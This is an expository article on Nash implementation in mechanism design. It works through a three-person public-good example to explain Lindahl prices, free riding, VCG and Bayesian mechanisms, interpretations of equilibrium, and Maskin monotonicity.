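# Nash implementation of optimal allocations when preferences and limits are private

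## The allocation problem and what it means to solve it by Nash equilibrium

Nash implementation is a method for reaching a good collective decision when each member of a group knows only its own preferences and limits. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory that starts with a desired result and looks for rules that will bring it about. The group may be neighbours paying for a shared lamp, or users of a mobile network whose signals interfere with one another. A designer writes rules that fix what each member may report and which allocation and payments follow from the reports. Self-interested members are expected to end up at a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, where nobody gains by changing only their own report. The rules succeed if the allocation there is the one a fully informed planner would have chosen.

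### The planner's problem

Sharma and Teneketzis (2012), in *Local public good provisioning in networks*, state the problem for a network of N users. User i takes an action aᵢ, a single number such as a power level, which must lie within the range of actions the user can actually carry out. The user draws utility uᵢ from the actions that affect it, its own among them, and pays a tax tᵢ, which is a subsidy when negative. Utility is concave, which means roughly that each further step in the same direction is worth no more than the step before it. A planner who knew everything would then

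maximise u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N, with every action feasible and the taxes adding up to zero.

The problem has a best set of actions, called the centralised optimum, which textbook methods can find. Taxes cancel out of the sum because what one user pays another receives, so the optimum determines the actions but not who pays whom. This matters later because a designer can use payments to change what users want to do without reducing the sum.

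No one has all the information needed to compute the optimal allocation. Sharma and Teneketzis consider a base station that must decide how much power to spend on each phone's signal. How well a phone receives depends on the noise around it and on how much of the signal reaches it, and only the phone can measure either. Limits can be private too. An advertiser buying display slots on websites may be able to afford only a certain number, and others may not know that number. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, notes that private limits make the designer's task more complex, because the designer no longer knows what is feasible. So besides choosing poorly because preferences are unknown, the designer may choose an allocation that can't be carried out.

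Asking people for their preferences does not solve this problem. Groves and Ledyard (1977) point out in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* that a government cannot check the preferences people report, and that people know it cannot.

### Three people and one shared good

A small example can be calculated entirely by hand. In *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) ran a laboratory experiment with groups of three students. Each group chooses the quantity of a public good, which all three enjoy in full whoever pays for it, and each unit costs 12. Person i values x units at Aᵢx − x², where A is 22 for person 1, 16 for person 2 and 28 for person 3. Each person's payoff is that value minus their tax, a form of utility economists call quasi-linear. Each person knows only their own A.

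The marginal value, that is, the value of a little more of the good, is Aᵢ − 2x. Since everybody enjoys each unit, the group's gain from a further unit is the sum of the three marginal values, and the group should keep buying until that sum has fallen to the cost:

(22 − 2x) + (16 − 2x) + (28 − 2x) = 12, so 66 − 6x = 12 and x = 9.

This is the Samuelson condition, named after the economist Paul Samuelson. Nine units are worth 117, 63 and 171 to the three people, for a total of 351. They cost 108, which leaves a surplus of 243. Eight or ten units would each leave 240.

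The optimum depends on people's limits as well as their preferences. If one of the three produced the good, and only it knew that its workshop could make at most 7 units, the best attainable surplus would be 231. A rule that called for 9 units could not be carried out, however accurately it had measured everyone's preferences.

To divide a cost such as this 108, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each person face a personal price per unit, with the prices adding up to the cost of a unit. Taking that price as given, each person asks for the quantity at which marginal value equals price. When the prices lead everyone to ask for the same quantity, the result is a Lindahl allocation. In the example, the prices must equal the marginal values at 9 units, which are 22 − 18 = 4, 16 − 18 = −2 and 28 − 18 = 10. They add up to 12, the cost of a unit.

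| Person | A | Value of 9 units | Price per unit | Tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 117 | 4 | 36 | 81 |
| 2 | 16 | 63 | −2 | −18 | 81 |
| 3 | 28 | 171 | 10 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 66 | 351 | 12 | 108 | 243 |

Person 2's price is negative because person 2's value peaks at 8 units and then declines, so the ninth unit does a little harm. If the good were hours of light from a shared lamp, person 2 would be the neighbour whose bedroom faces it, and the 18 would be compensation. The payoffs are equal because all three value functions happen to have the same curvature, which means each person keeps x², or 81, at Lindahl prices.

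### Free riding

Suppose now that each person buys as many units as they like at 12 apiece, with no other rules, and everyone enjoys the total. Groves and Ledyard call this the "naive government" and show that it goes wrong because a buyer weighs the full cost of a unit against only their own benefit from it.

The loss is clearest if all three people have A = 22. The optimum is still 9 units with a surplus of 243, because the three A's still add up to 66. But each person will pay for more only while 22 − 2x exceeds 12, so buying stops at a total of 5 units, whoever bought them. The surplus is then 330 − 75 − 60 = 195. A sixth unit would cost 12 and be worth 33 to the group, but nobody buys it because it would be worth only 11 to the buyer.

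With the original values the loss is much smaller. Person 3 keeps buying until 28 − 2x = 12, at 8 units. The good's marginal value is then 6 to person 1 and zero to person 2, so neither buys any. The surplus is 240, only 3 short of the best possible. The loss is this small only because person 3 values the good enough to pay for almost the optimal amount alone. The payoffs are unequal, at 112 for person 1, who pays nothing, and 64 for each of the others.

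Even so, the group could do better. If it buys 9 units and sets taxes of 4, −2 and 106, the payoffs become 113, 65 and 65, and everyone is better off by 1. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. With quasi-linear utility, the Pareto optimal outcomes are exactly those that maximize the surplus and collect exactly the cost, because a larger surplus can always be divided through taxes so that everyone gains. All three people would vote for the better plan if someone proposed it, but nobody can, because working it out requires all three values of A.

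Networks show the same pattern. Sharma and Teneketzis describe earlier work by Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton, in which each user of a network chooses how much effort to make and the neighbours share the benefit. In some equilibria, a few users make all the effort and the rest free-ride. The best equilibria are among these, but none reaches the maximum total welfare.

### Mechanisms and their equilibria

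A collection box is a mechanism, though a poor one. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström 2002) defines a mechanism, or game form, as a message space for each participant and an outcome function. A message space is the set of messages a participant may send. The outcome function is a rule that turns every possible combination of messages into an outcome, here a quantity of the good and a tax for each person. The dimension of a message space is how many numbers a message contains. For the collection box it is one, because each person sends only the number of units they offer to buy.

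A Nash equilibrium is a combination of messages from which no participant gains by changing only its own message. Equivalently, in a form useful for proofs, each participant likes the resulting outcome at least as well as any other it could bring about by changing its message while the others keep theirs fixed. When people's preferences change, the mechanism stays the same, but the game they play changes, and in general so do its equilibria. Economists call a full specification of everyone's preferences a state. A designer who does not know the state needs one mechanism that works in every state that might arise.

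Lindahl's prices suggest one possible mechanism, in which each person reports a number rᵢ, zero or more, as their A. The planner treats the reports as true, provides x = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − 12)/6 units, or none if that is negative, and charges person i a price of rᵢ − 2x per unit. Honest reports produce the table above. Groves and Ledyard study a more general version, in which people report whole schedules of marginal values, and conclude that it gives people a reason to lie and provides too little of the good.

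In the example, if the other two are honest and person 1 reports 16 instead of 22, the planner provides 8 units and charges person 1 nothing, for a payoff of 112 instead of 81. So honesty is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has reports of 10, 4 and 16, each exactly 12 below the truth. If the others report 4 and 16, person 1's report amounts to choosing a quantity x at a price of 4x − 8 per unit, which gives a payoff of 22x − x² − (4x − 8)x = 30x − 5x². This is largest at x = 3, which person 1 gets by reporting 10. The same check works for the other two.

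The group therefore ends up with 3 units and a surplus of 135, far less than the 240 it would have got from the collection box. The prices are still 4, −2 and 10, so each unit's cost is divided exactly as Lindahl wanted, but the false reports badly distort the quantity.

### What counts as a solution

A mechanism implements the designer's goal if its equilibria match that goal in every state. Maskin and Sjöström distinguish full from weak implementation. Under full implementation, the equilibrium outcomes in each state are exactly the desired outcomes. Under weak implementation, equilibria exist and every equilibrium outcome is desired, but some desired outcomes may never arise.

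The example with three people shows the difference. If the goal is only to maximize surplus and cover the cost, the desired outcomes are 9 units with any of the infinitely many sets of taxes that add up to 108. A mechanism that always led to the Lindahl taxes would implement this goal weakly, but it would fully implement the narrower goal of reaching the Lindahl allocation. Sharma and Teneketzis use "implement" in the weaker sense for their network, where it matters only that every equilibrium is optimal. That is enough for a designer who cares only about the total.

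Both versions concern all the equilibria, so a scheme with one good equilibrium and many bad ones does not count as implementation in either sense. Suppose the three people know one another's values but the planner does not. The planner could have each of them report all three A's and then act on whatever at least two of them agree on. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because one person cannot change the outcome when the other two agree. But as Maskin and Sjöström observe of schemes like this, a shared lie is an equilibrium for the same reason. If all three falsely claim that the values are 10, 4 and 16, the planner provides 3 units, and no single person can change that.

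A mechanism is individually rational if everyone is at least as well off at equilibrium as at some stated fallback. The usual fallback is no shared good and no payment. In the example this is worth zero, so the Lindahl payoff of 81 meets the condition. The result depends on the fallback, because if the group would instead return to the collection box, person 1 would get 112 rather than 81 and would prefer to stay out.

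Budget balance means that the payments add up to the cost of the allocation. In Sharma and Teneketzis's network there is no outside cost to cover, so the taxes must add up to zero and the network operator only passes money between users. Some mechanisms balance the budget only at their equilibria, while others balance it for every combination of messages, which is useful if people take time to reach an equilibrium or never quite reach one.

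These properties are independent of whether a mechanism finds the right allocation. The scheme of reported A's balances its budget whatever people report, since the three prices add up to 12 whenever it provides anything, and at its equilibrium each person is left with 45, well above zero. But it does not find the right allocation, which was the only reason to adopt it.

### Where the question came from

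The classic statement of the informational half of the problem is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if we had all the relevant facts, but that society's problem is to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". His answer was the price system, in which a single number conveys the little that each person needs to know.

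That answer works less well for shared goods, where there is no single market price to respond to. Samuelson argued in 1954 that no way of allocating resources could ensure the right amount of them, because each person gains by sending "false signals" and feigning a lack of interest. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, describes how the economist Leonid Hurwicz turned such conjectures into questions that could be settled by proof. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system for exchanging messages, with a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every set of messages. Early research mostly concerned how much communication and computation a mechanism needs. In 1972 Hurwicz added incentives, and the first major result was discouraging. In a standard economy where people trade private goods, no mechanism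 can guarantee a Pareto optimal outcome while also making honesty every participant's best policy whatever the others do and leaving nobody worse off for taking part.

In the late 1970s, economists got around this obstacle by requiring only that each participant's message be a best reply to the messages the others send at equilibrium. Groves and Ledyard published tax rules in 1977 under which every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, although the cost shares are not Lindahl's. Hurwicz in 1979 and Mark Walker in 1981 adapted the idea to reach the Lindahl allocation itself. Eric Maskin asked more generally which goals any mechanism could implement in Nash equilibrium, and found a condition, now known as Maskin monotonicity, that every such goal must satisfy. His paper circulated from 1977 but did not appear in a journal until 1999.

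## Why Nash equilibrium, when no one knows the others' preferences

To predict what a mechanism will lead to, a designer must assume something about how people choose their messages. Economists call this assumption a solution concept. Much of the case for Nash equilibrium rests on problems with other solution concepts, even though those seem to fit private preferences better. Nash equilibrium looks like an odd choice because person 1 in the example knows that their own A is 22 but not that the others' are 16 and 28, so it is hard to see how person 1 could predict the others' messages and reply to them.

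### Making honesty the best policy

The safest behaviour to design for is a dominant strategy, a message that is best for a person whatever the others send, so that person doesn't need to know or guess anything about them. By Allan Gibbard's revelation principle, the designer can consider only rules that ask people for their preferences and make honesty a dominant strategy.

Often no rules that make honesty a dominant strategy can reach the goal. Hurwicz proved this for private goods in 1972, and Maskin and Sjöström credit John Ledyard and John Roberts with the same result for public goods in 1974. Hurwicz required only that honesty be a best reply when everybody else is honest too. But since the others' preferences, and so their honest reports, could be anything, this amounts to requiring that honesty be a best reply to whatever they might report. For voting, Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite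 proved that if three or more results are possible and voters may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship makes honesty dominant.

These theorems allow for a wide range of preferences. If everyone instead has quasi-linear utility, as in the example, some rules choose the efficient quantity and make honest reporting a dominant strategy. Economists call them VCG mechanisms, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed them. In the best-known version, the pivot mechanism, each person pays a fixed share of the cost plus a tax equal to the loss that their report causes the others.

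Suppose each person's share is 4 per unit. After paying it, persons 1, 2 and 3 get 18x − x², 12x − x² and 24x − x² from x units. The planner asks for the A's and provides 9 units, the quantity that maximizes the total. Without person 3, the other two together get 30x − 2x², which is largest at 7.5 units, where it equals 112.5. At 9 units they get 108, so person 3 pays the difference, 4.5, as a tax.

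| Person | Value of 9 units | Cost share | Best quantity for the other two | Pivot tax | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 63 | 36 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 171 | 36 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 130.5 |
| Total | 351 | 108 | | 9 | 234 |

If person 3 exaggerated and reported 34, the planner would provide 10 units, the tax would rise to 12.5 and person 3 would end up with 127.5. Reporting 22 would also give 127.5. No one can gain by lying, because each person's payoff equals the total surplus minus an amount that only the others' reports affect. Person 3 therefore wants the planner to maximise the true surplus, and an honest report leads the planner to do so.

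The planner collects 117 for a good that costs 108, and returning the extra 9 can undermine the incentives. If the three people split it equally, person 2 would gain by reporting 10 instead of 16. The total tax would rise to 21, and with a third of it returned, person 2's payoff would be 26.5 instead of 25.5.

Groves and Martin Loeb found an exception in 1975. If the planner knows that every value has the form Aᵢx − x², the planner can pay each person one twenty-fourth of the squared difference between the other two reports. These rebates are 6, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to exactly 9. Nobody can influence their own rebate, so honest reporting remains a dominant strategy. This works only if the planner knows the shape of everyone's value function, which is private in most applications.

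Without that knowledge, no rebates will work, as a yes-or-no choice shows. Suppose a lamp for three people costs 12, and each person might value it at 10, 0 or some other amount. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, if values can be anything, honesty is a dominant strategy and the choice is optimal only when each person's payoff is the total surplus minus an amount hᵢ that depends only on the others' reports. If payments exactly cover the cost, the three payoffs add up to the surplus, so h₁ + h₂ + h₃ must equal twice the surplus. When each value is either 10 or 0, the surplus is 18 if all three people value the lamp at 10, 8 if two do, and 0 otherwise.

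The total of h₁ + h₂ + h₃ over the four cases in which an odd number of people value the lamp at 10, minus the total over the other four cases, must be zero. Changing person i's value moves a case from one group to the other without changing hᵢ, so every h cancels. But h₁ + h₂ + h₃ must also equal twice the surplus in each case, and the same calculation with twice the surplus gives 36 − (3 × 16) = −12, so no such amounts exist.

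The pivot mechanism can also leave people worse off than if they had not taken part. If person 2's A were 10, the planner would provide 8 units, worth 16 to person 2, and charge 32 for them plus a tax of 12.5.

Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, studies a planner who chooses among several options, one of them the status quo. The planner wants to pick the option with the largest surplus, leave nobody worse off than under the status quo, use no outside subsidy and give everyone a dominant strategy. Nakamura works out what the planner would have to know to achieve all of these aims. For n people, it is enough to know that any positive surplus lies between (n − 1)r/n and r for some number r. For three people, that means between two-thirds of r and r. To balance the budget exactly, the planner must know the surplus exactly. Nakamura proves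 that neither requirement can be loosened.

The two-thirds follows from everyone's payoff being the surplus minus a fixed amount h. Nobody loses if h is at most the smallest possible surplus, and no subsidy is necessary if h is at least two-thirds of the largest possible surplus. In the example, the surplus is 243. A planner who knew only that it was between 200 and 300 would set h at 200, which would leave each person with 43 and waste 114. A planner who knew that it was 243 could leave each person with 81 and waste nothing, but would hardly need a mechanism to find the quantity, because the largest surplus in the example is always 3x², so 243 means 9 units.

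### Relying on shared beliefs

Without a dominant strategy, participants have to guess what the others will send. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each participant assigns probabilities to the others' preferences and picks the message that does best on average. The designer normally assumes that all participants start from the same probabilities and that the designer knows them.

A scheme that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979 balances the budget. Each person pays for the expected effect of their report on the others, instead of its actual effect. This expected effect depends only on the person's own report, so the planner can pass the payment on to the others without changing anyone's incentives.

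Suppose everybody believes that the A's are independent draws averaging 22, and that the good will be worth providing. With equal cost shares, the tax on a report r is (r − 22)²/18, split equally between the other two people. Persons 2 and 3 each pay a tax of 2, and person 1 pays none. The payoffs are 83, 26 and 134, which add up to the full 243.

But if person 2 privately believes, correctly, that the other two A's average 25, their best report drops from the honest 16 to 14. Participation is a problem here too, because a person 2 whose A was 10 would end up 23 worse off than with no good at all. Sharma and Teneketzis reject the Bayesian approach for their network for a more basic reason. Their users have no prior beliefs about one another's utilities or limits, so there are no probabilities to work with.

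### An equilibrium as a resting point

Nash equilibrium is usually interpreted to mean that people correctly predict one another's messages. Maskin and Sjöström explain that this is justified by complete information, meaning that everyone knows everyone's preferences. This assumption can be reasonable when two business partners know each other well and only the court that will enforce their contract doesn't know their preferences. Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, call common knowledge of preferences "at best a simplifying assumption", especially when many preferences are possible. The assumption is false for a network of phones that measure their own reception.

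Network designers therefore use another interpretation, in which participants send messages, see the results, and adjust until nobody wants to change. Sharma and Teneketzis trace this to Nash, who called it the "mass action" interpretation, and they quote a description by Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, in which users "grope their way to a stationary message". Neither pair specifies how users adjust. They need only the fact that messages cannot stop changing while somebody would gain by changing theirs, so any messages that do stop changing must form a Nash equilibrium.

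Under this interpretation, nobody needs to know anyone else's preferences. In the scheme where a planner believes the reported A's, if person 1 sees reports of 4 and 16 from the others, they need only their own A of 22 to work out that their best reply is 10. Groves and Ledyard compare this with a market, where shoppers take prices as given without knowing what determines them. Participants in their mechanism likewise take the others' messages as given, and need to know only the average of those messages and a measure of their spread.

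This interpretation doesn't establish that messages will settle. Whether they do depends on the mechanism. Preferences and limits also have to stay the same while people adjust their messages, as Sharma and Teneketzis assume. That is plausible for a phone on a desk but less so for one in a moving car.

### A participant who keeps up a pretence

Maskin and Sjöström object that such naive adjustment is hard to reconcile with rational behaviour, because a fully rational participant would exploit others who simply respond to whatever they see.

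The example shows how much a person can gain by responding dishonestly. Suppose the group uses a mechanism whose Nash equilibria all give the Lindahl allocation, such as Walker's (1981), and that messages always settle. Persons 2 and 3 respond honestly, but person 1 always responds as someone with A = 0.4 would. The messages then settle where they would for a group with A's of 0.4, 16 and 28, at (44.4 − 12)/6 = 5.4 units. Person 1's price is 0.4 − 10.8 = −10.4 per unit, a total subsidy of about 56. The 5.4 units are actually worth about 90 to person 1, whose surplus is therefore about 146 instead of 81. The surplus of each of the others falls from 81 to about 29, and the total surplus falls from 243 to about 204.

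The 0.4 comes from the same kind of calculation as before. By choosing which value of A to act as if they had, person 1 in effect chooses a quantity x at a price of 4x − 32 per unit. Their payoff is 54x − 5x², which is largest at x = 5.4.

This is consistent with the theorem that every Nash equilibrium of the mechanism is optimal, because the theorem covers equilibria for people's true preferences and this resting point isn't one. At 5.4 units, one more unit is worth about 11 to person 1 and comes with a subsidy of about 10, so person 1 would like many more. Under Walker's rules a person's price depends only on the others' messages, so person 1 could immediately ask for 16.2 units and get about 262 until the others reacted. To keep up the pretence, person 1 has to pass up that gain in every round to keep the 146.

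The dominant-strategy impossibility in effect applies here again. Choosing which preferences to act out is the same problem as choosing which to report to a planner who will then impose the Lindahl allocation, and honesty is not a dominant strategy in that problem. If all three people pretended as cleverly as they could, they would again be playing the game of reported A's, which results in 3 units and a surplus of 135.

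Pretending is less of a problem in Nash's own version of mass action, where each role has a large population of players and different people meet each time, so one pretender would barely change what the others learned to expect. But three neighbours, or the fixed users of a network, keep dealing with the same people. A larger group does not help either when the good is shared. Among a hundred people with value functions like these, one who acted as if A were 0 instead of 22 would reduce the quantity by only 0.11 units but lower their own price by nearly 22.

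There is some evidence on the other side. Maskin and Sjöström cite experiments by Vernon Smith in which groups were more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium when players did not know one another's payoffs, and they suggest that manipulating an opponent with unknown payoffs may be too difficult to attempt. In the three-person example, though, manipulation takes very little knowledge. Understating A by any amount helps person 1 as long as the others respond honestly, and acting as if A were 0 does almost as well as the ideal 0.4. But person 1 can't know whether the others are pretending too. If they were acting as if their A's were 4 and 16, person 1 would get only about 31 by pretending A was 0, less than the 45 from pretending it was 10.

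### Slight doubts about preferences

Some mechanism designers assume more than Nash equilibrium, for example that people also avoid dominated messages. A message is dominated if another message never does worse and sometimes does better. These extra assumptions, called refinements, eliminate unwanted equilibria and make many more goals attainable. But *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2003) shows that this gain can vanish if people have even the slightest doubt about the true preferences.

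One of their examples has two players, here called Row and Column, and three possible outcomes, a, b and c. Row always prefers c to a and a to b. Column always likes a best, but prefers b to c in state one and c to b in state two. The designer wants a in state one and c in state two, and asks each player to name a state.

| | Column names one | Column names two |
|---|---|---|
| Row names one | a | a |
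| Row names two | b | c |

In state one, the only equilibrium is for both to name one, which gives the intended outcome, a. In state two, both naming two is an equilibrium and gives c. But both naming one is also an equilibrium, and it gives the wrong outcome. Row alone could only change the outcome to b, which is no better for Row, and Column alone can't change it. The refinement eliminates this equilibrium because, in state two, naming one never helps Column and gives b instead of c if Row names two.

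Now suppose Column is almost, but not completely, certain that the state is two. If Row named two only when the state was really one, Column would do better by naming one and getting b. So naming one is no longer a dominated message, and the bad equilibrium survives however small the doubt. Chung and Ely prove that, when people are never indifferent between outcomes that differ for them personally, no mechanism can avoid this problem unless the goal satisfies Maskin monotonicity, which plain Nash implementation requires anyway. They also show that, with three or more people and slightly stronger versions of Maskin's conditions, a mechanism exists that withstands such doubts.

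This counts in favour of plain Nash equilibrium, but less strongly in the setting studied here, because the argument works only if Column is unsure of Column's own preferences. When people know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's, a dominated message stays dominated, and Chung and Ely are much less concerned about the problem. In the three-person example everyone knows their own A, though a neighbour who has never slept next to a street lamp might not know theirs.

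### Designing for altruists

So far everyone has been selfish. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, find that kinder participants make the task harder. They study Berge equilibrium, in which each person's message stays fixed while all the others together do the best they can for that person. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two selfish players betray each other, this leads both to cooperate.

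The collection box game has no Berge equilibrium, because no set of purchases pleases all three people. Person 1's value peaks at 11 units, so to please person 1 the other two should buy until there are 11. The total should be 8 to please person 2 and 14 to please person 3.

A mechanism has to cope with such conflicting obligations in every state that might arise, which limits what it can achieve. Savva and colleagues prove that any goal a designer can fully implement among these altruists can also be fully implemented among selfish people. The reverse fails for some goals, such as the king-maker rule, under which one person picks who will decide. If people may rank the outcomes in any strict order, the only efficient rules that altruists can implement are dictatorships. This theorem does not cover the three-person example, where everyone is known to prefer more money to less. Altruism here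 is also a way of playing. When concern for others is instead part of people's preferences, Savva and colleagues note, Serkan Kucuksenel found in 2012 that more altruism tends to bring the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

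## Testing whether a goal can be implemented at all

Before specifying messages or taxes, a designer can check whether any mechanism could reach the goal in Nash equilibrium. The check needs only the goal and a list of the states that might arise. If no mechanism can reach the goal, the designer has to change either the goal or the kind of equilibrium.

### Maskin monotonicity

A goal F gives, for each state θ, the set F(θ) of desired outcomes. Person i's lower contour set at an outcome a, written Lᵢ(a, θ), contains every outcome that person i likes no better than a when the state is θ. The goal is Maskin monotonic if the following holds for every outcome a and every two states θ and θ′:

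if a is in F(θ), and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every person i, then a is in F(θ′).

The inclusion means that if person i liked an alternative no better than a in the old state, they still like it no better than a in the new one. So a has not fallen in their ranking relative to any alternative, though it may have risen.

Maskin proved that every Nash-implementable goal has this property. Suppose a mechanism implements F and a is desired in θ. Then some combination of messages m is a Nash equilibrium in θ and leads to a. Nobody can gain by changing only their own message, so every outcome that person i could reach from m lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). If a falls in nobody's ranking between θ and θ′, all those outcomes also lie in Lᵢ(a, θ′), so m is also an equilibrium in θ′ and still leads to a. Since the mechanism implements F, a must be desired in θ′.

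The condition is easier to use in its contrapositive form. If outcome a is desired in one state but not in another, someone must like a at least as much as some other outcome b in the first state but prefer b in the second. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this person the "whistle-blower" and b the "test allocation".

Suppose the goal is the Lindahl allocation and person 1's A drops from 22 to 16, so that the optimum falls from 9 units to 8. Person 1 can be the whistle-blower, with 8 units and a tax of 34 as the test allocation. When A is 22, person 1 gets a payoff of 78 from the test allocation and 81 from the old Lindahl outcome of 9 units and a tax of 36. When A is 16, the test allocation gives 30 and the old outcome gives 27. A mechanism can therefore let person 1 switch to the test allocation at the old equilibrium, since person 1 gains by switching only after A drops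 to 16, and the old equilibrium then fails.

### Surplus, Lindahl prices and equal shares

With quasi-linear utility, rankings are simple to compare. An outcome with 9 units falls in nobody's ranking if, for every other quantity x, each person would gain no more value by moving from 9 units to x in the new state than in the old one.

The goal of maximising the surplus and covering the cost, with any division of the taxes, passes the test. If no single person's gain from moving to x has grown, the group's total gain hasn't grown either. That total was no larger than the extra cost in the old state, because 9 units was optimal, so it is still no larger and 9 units is still optimal. The taxes still add up to 108, so the old allocation still meets the goal.

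The Lindahl rule passes for a similar reason. At a price of 4 per unit, person 1 likes 9 units for 36 at least as well as any other quantity x for 4x, so all of those alternatives are in person 1's lower contour set. If person 1's preferences change but the outcome doesn't fall relative to any of these alternatives, 9 units is still a best choice at that price. The same is true of the other two people, and the prices still add up to 12, so the rule still selects the outcome. This argument assumes that every quantity a person might ask for is feasible.

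Suppose the planner wants to maximise the surplus and share it equally. With the original values, each person gets 81, which happens to be the Lindahl outcome. If person 1's value changes from 22x − x² to 40x − 2x², the marginal value at 9 units is still 40 − 36 = 4, so the optimum is still 9 units. Person 1 now gains (x − 9)² less from moving to any other quantity x, and the others' preferences are unchanged, so the old outcome ranks at least as high for everyone as before. Monotonicity therefore requires it to remain desired. But 9 units are now worth 198 to person 1, which raises the surplus from 243 to 324 and equal shares to 108 each, so the old outcome is no longer desired and the planner's goal is not monotonic.

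| Person | Old value of 9 units | Old tax | New value of 9 units | New tax for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 36 | 198 | 90 |
| 2 | 63 | −18 | 63 | −45 |
| 3 | 171 | 90 | 171 | 63 |
| Total | 351 | 108 | 432 | 108 |

No mechanism can implement equal division if both states are possible. Persons 2 and 3 would prefer the new taxes, but their rankings are the same in both states, so any alternative that tempts them away from the old outcome in the new state would also have tempted them in the old one. Person 1's ranking did change, but in favor of the old outcome. Any mechanism that gives equal shares in the old state therefore also has an equilibrium in the new state that leaves person 1 with 162 and the others with 81 each. Weak implementation doesn't help, because it only lets a mechanism leave out some of the desired outcomes, and equal division has just one in each state.

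The failure of equal division depends on what the planner knows. If the planner were sure that every value had the form Aᵢx − x², equal division would always coincide with the Lindahl allocation and would pass the test.

In *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, Laffont and Maskin (1982) prove a general version of this for quasi-linear utility. If a goal has one outcome per state, meets some mild conditions on how the quantity varies with preferences, and is Nash implementable, then each person's payment can depend only on the chosen quantity and on everyone's marginal values at that quantity. Lindahl taxes satisfy this condition because they equal marginal value times quantity. Equal shares don't, because they depend on total values, which can differ widely between people with the same marginal values at 9 units.

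As in the example, the proof compares two value functions that have the same slope at the chosen quantity with a third that also has this slope there but curves more sharply than either. By monotonicity, the payments the goal prescribes for the first function must also be right for the third, and so must those it prescribes for the second. Since the goal allows only one outcome for the third, it must prescribe the same payments for all three.

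Laffont and Maskin also find that the rules for choosing the quantity are the same under Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies. However, a planner using Nash equilibrium can always find payments that balance the budget, which is generally impossible with dominant strategies if the planner wants the efficient quantity.

However, neither set of payments contains the other. When person 1's value changes to 40x − 2x², the pivot tax on person 3 drops from 4.5 to 3, because without person 3 the other two would now choose 8 units instead of 7.5. So the goal of 9 units with exactly the pivot payments fails the test, even though honesty is a dominant strategy in the pivot mechanism. The mechanism also has Nash equilibria in which people misreport. In the new state, person 1 can keep reporting 22x − x² without losing anything, since the quantity and person 1's own tax stay the same, but person 3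 then pays 4.5 instead of 3.

### Only rankings count

If each person ranks outcomes the same way in two states, each person's lower contour sets are also the same in both. Monotonicity, applied in both directions, then requires the two states to have the same desired outcomes. Such a goal is ordinal, meaning it depends on how people rank outcomes and not on how strongly they feel about them.

Suppose person 1 comes to enjoy both light and money twice as much, so that their payoff is 2(22x − x² − t). A planner who wanted to maximise total enjoyment would now give person 1 as much of the others' money as possible. But person 1 still ranks every pair of outcomes the same way, and so will choose the same messages as before in any mechanism. Maskin and Sjöström point out that using a stronger equilibrium concept than Nash doesn't help here, and that the restriction to people's rankings rules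 out utilitarianism and several forms of egalitarianism. It doesn't rule out surplus maximisation, which measures value by willingness to pay, because willingness to pay can be inferred from how people rank combinations of light and money.

Ordinality is not sufficient for implementation. Equal division of the surplus is ordinal if shares are counted in money, but it cannot be implemented. Many voting rules also fail. With three or more candidates and voters who may have any strict ranking, neither plurality voting (the candidate with the most first places wins) nor the Borda count (candidates get points for each place in a voter's ranking) can be implemented in Nash equilibrium, even weakly. If the goal must also name a single winner in each state, only dictatorships can be implemented, as with dominant strategies.

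Money avoids this impossibility by narrowing the range of possible preferences. Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Maskin showed in 1979 that when preferences vary widely enough, any Nash implementable goal that selects a single outcome also makes honesty a dominant strategy. Roughly, their condition is that for any two outcomes and any two rankings that don't disagree about them, some third ranking places both outcomes at least as favourably. Laffont and Maskin show that quasi-linear preferences are too restricted to meet this condition, because a person's willingness to pay to move from one quantity to another doesn't depend on how much money they have.

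### Goals at the edge of what is feasible

The Lindahl rule can violate monotonicity when the outcome lies at the limit of what is feasible. Suppose everyone knows that the workshop can make at most 9 units. The Lindahl allocation for the original values is at this limit, so it is still feasible. Now suppose person 3's A rises from 28 to 34. Person 3 minds losing units more than before, and no feasible alternative has more than 9 units, so the outcome has not fallen relative to any feasible alternative in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity therefore requires it to stay desired. But at the old price of 10, person 3 now asks for 12 units, so it is no longer a Lindahl allocation.

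Economists deal with this by changing the goal to the constrained Lindahl rule, under which each person asks for the best quantity that is both feasible and affordable at their price. Person 3 then asks for 9 units, and the rule still selects the outcome. Maskin and Sjöström describe this rule as the minimal monotonic extension of the Lindahl rule, meaning the smallest goal that includes every Lindahl allocation and passes the test. The Walrasian rule, which picks the outcomes of competitive markets in private goods, has the same problem, and Hurwicz, Maskin and Andrew Postlewaite worked out the same solution for it. Under certain conditions, every implementable goal that leaves people willing to take part includes the outcomes of these constrained rules.

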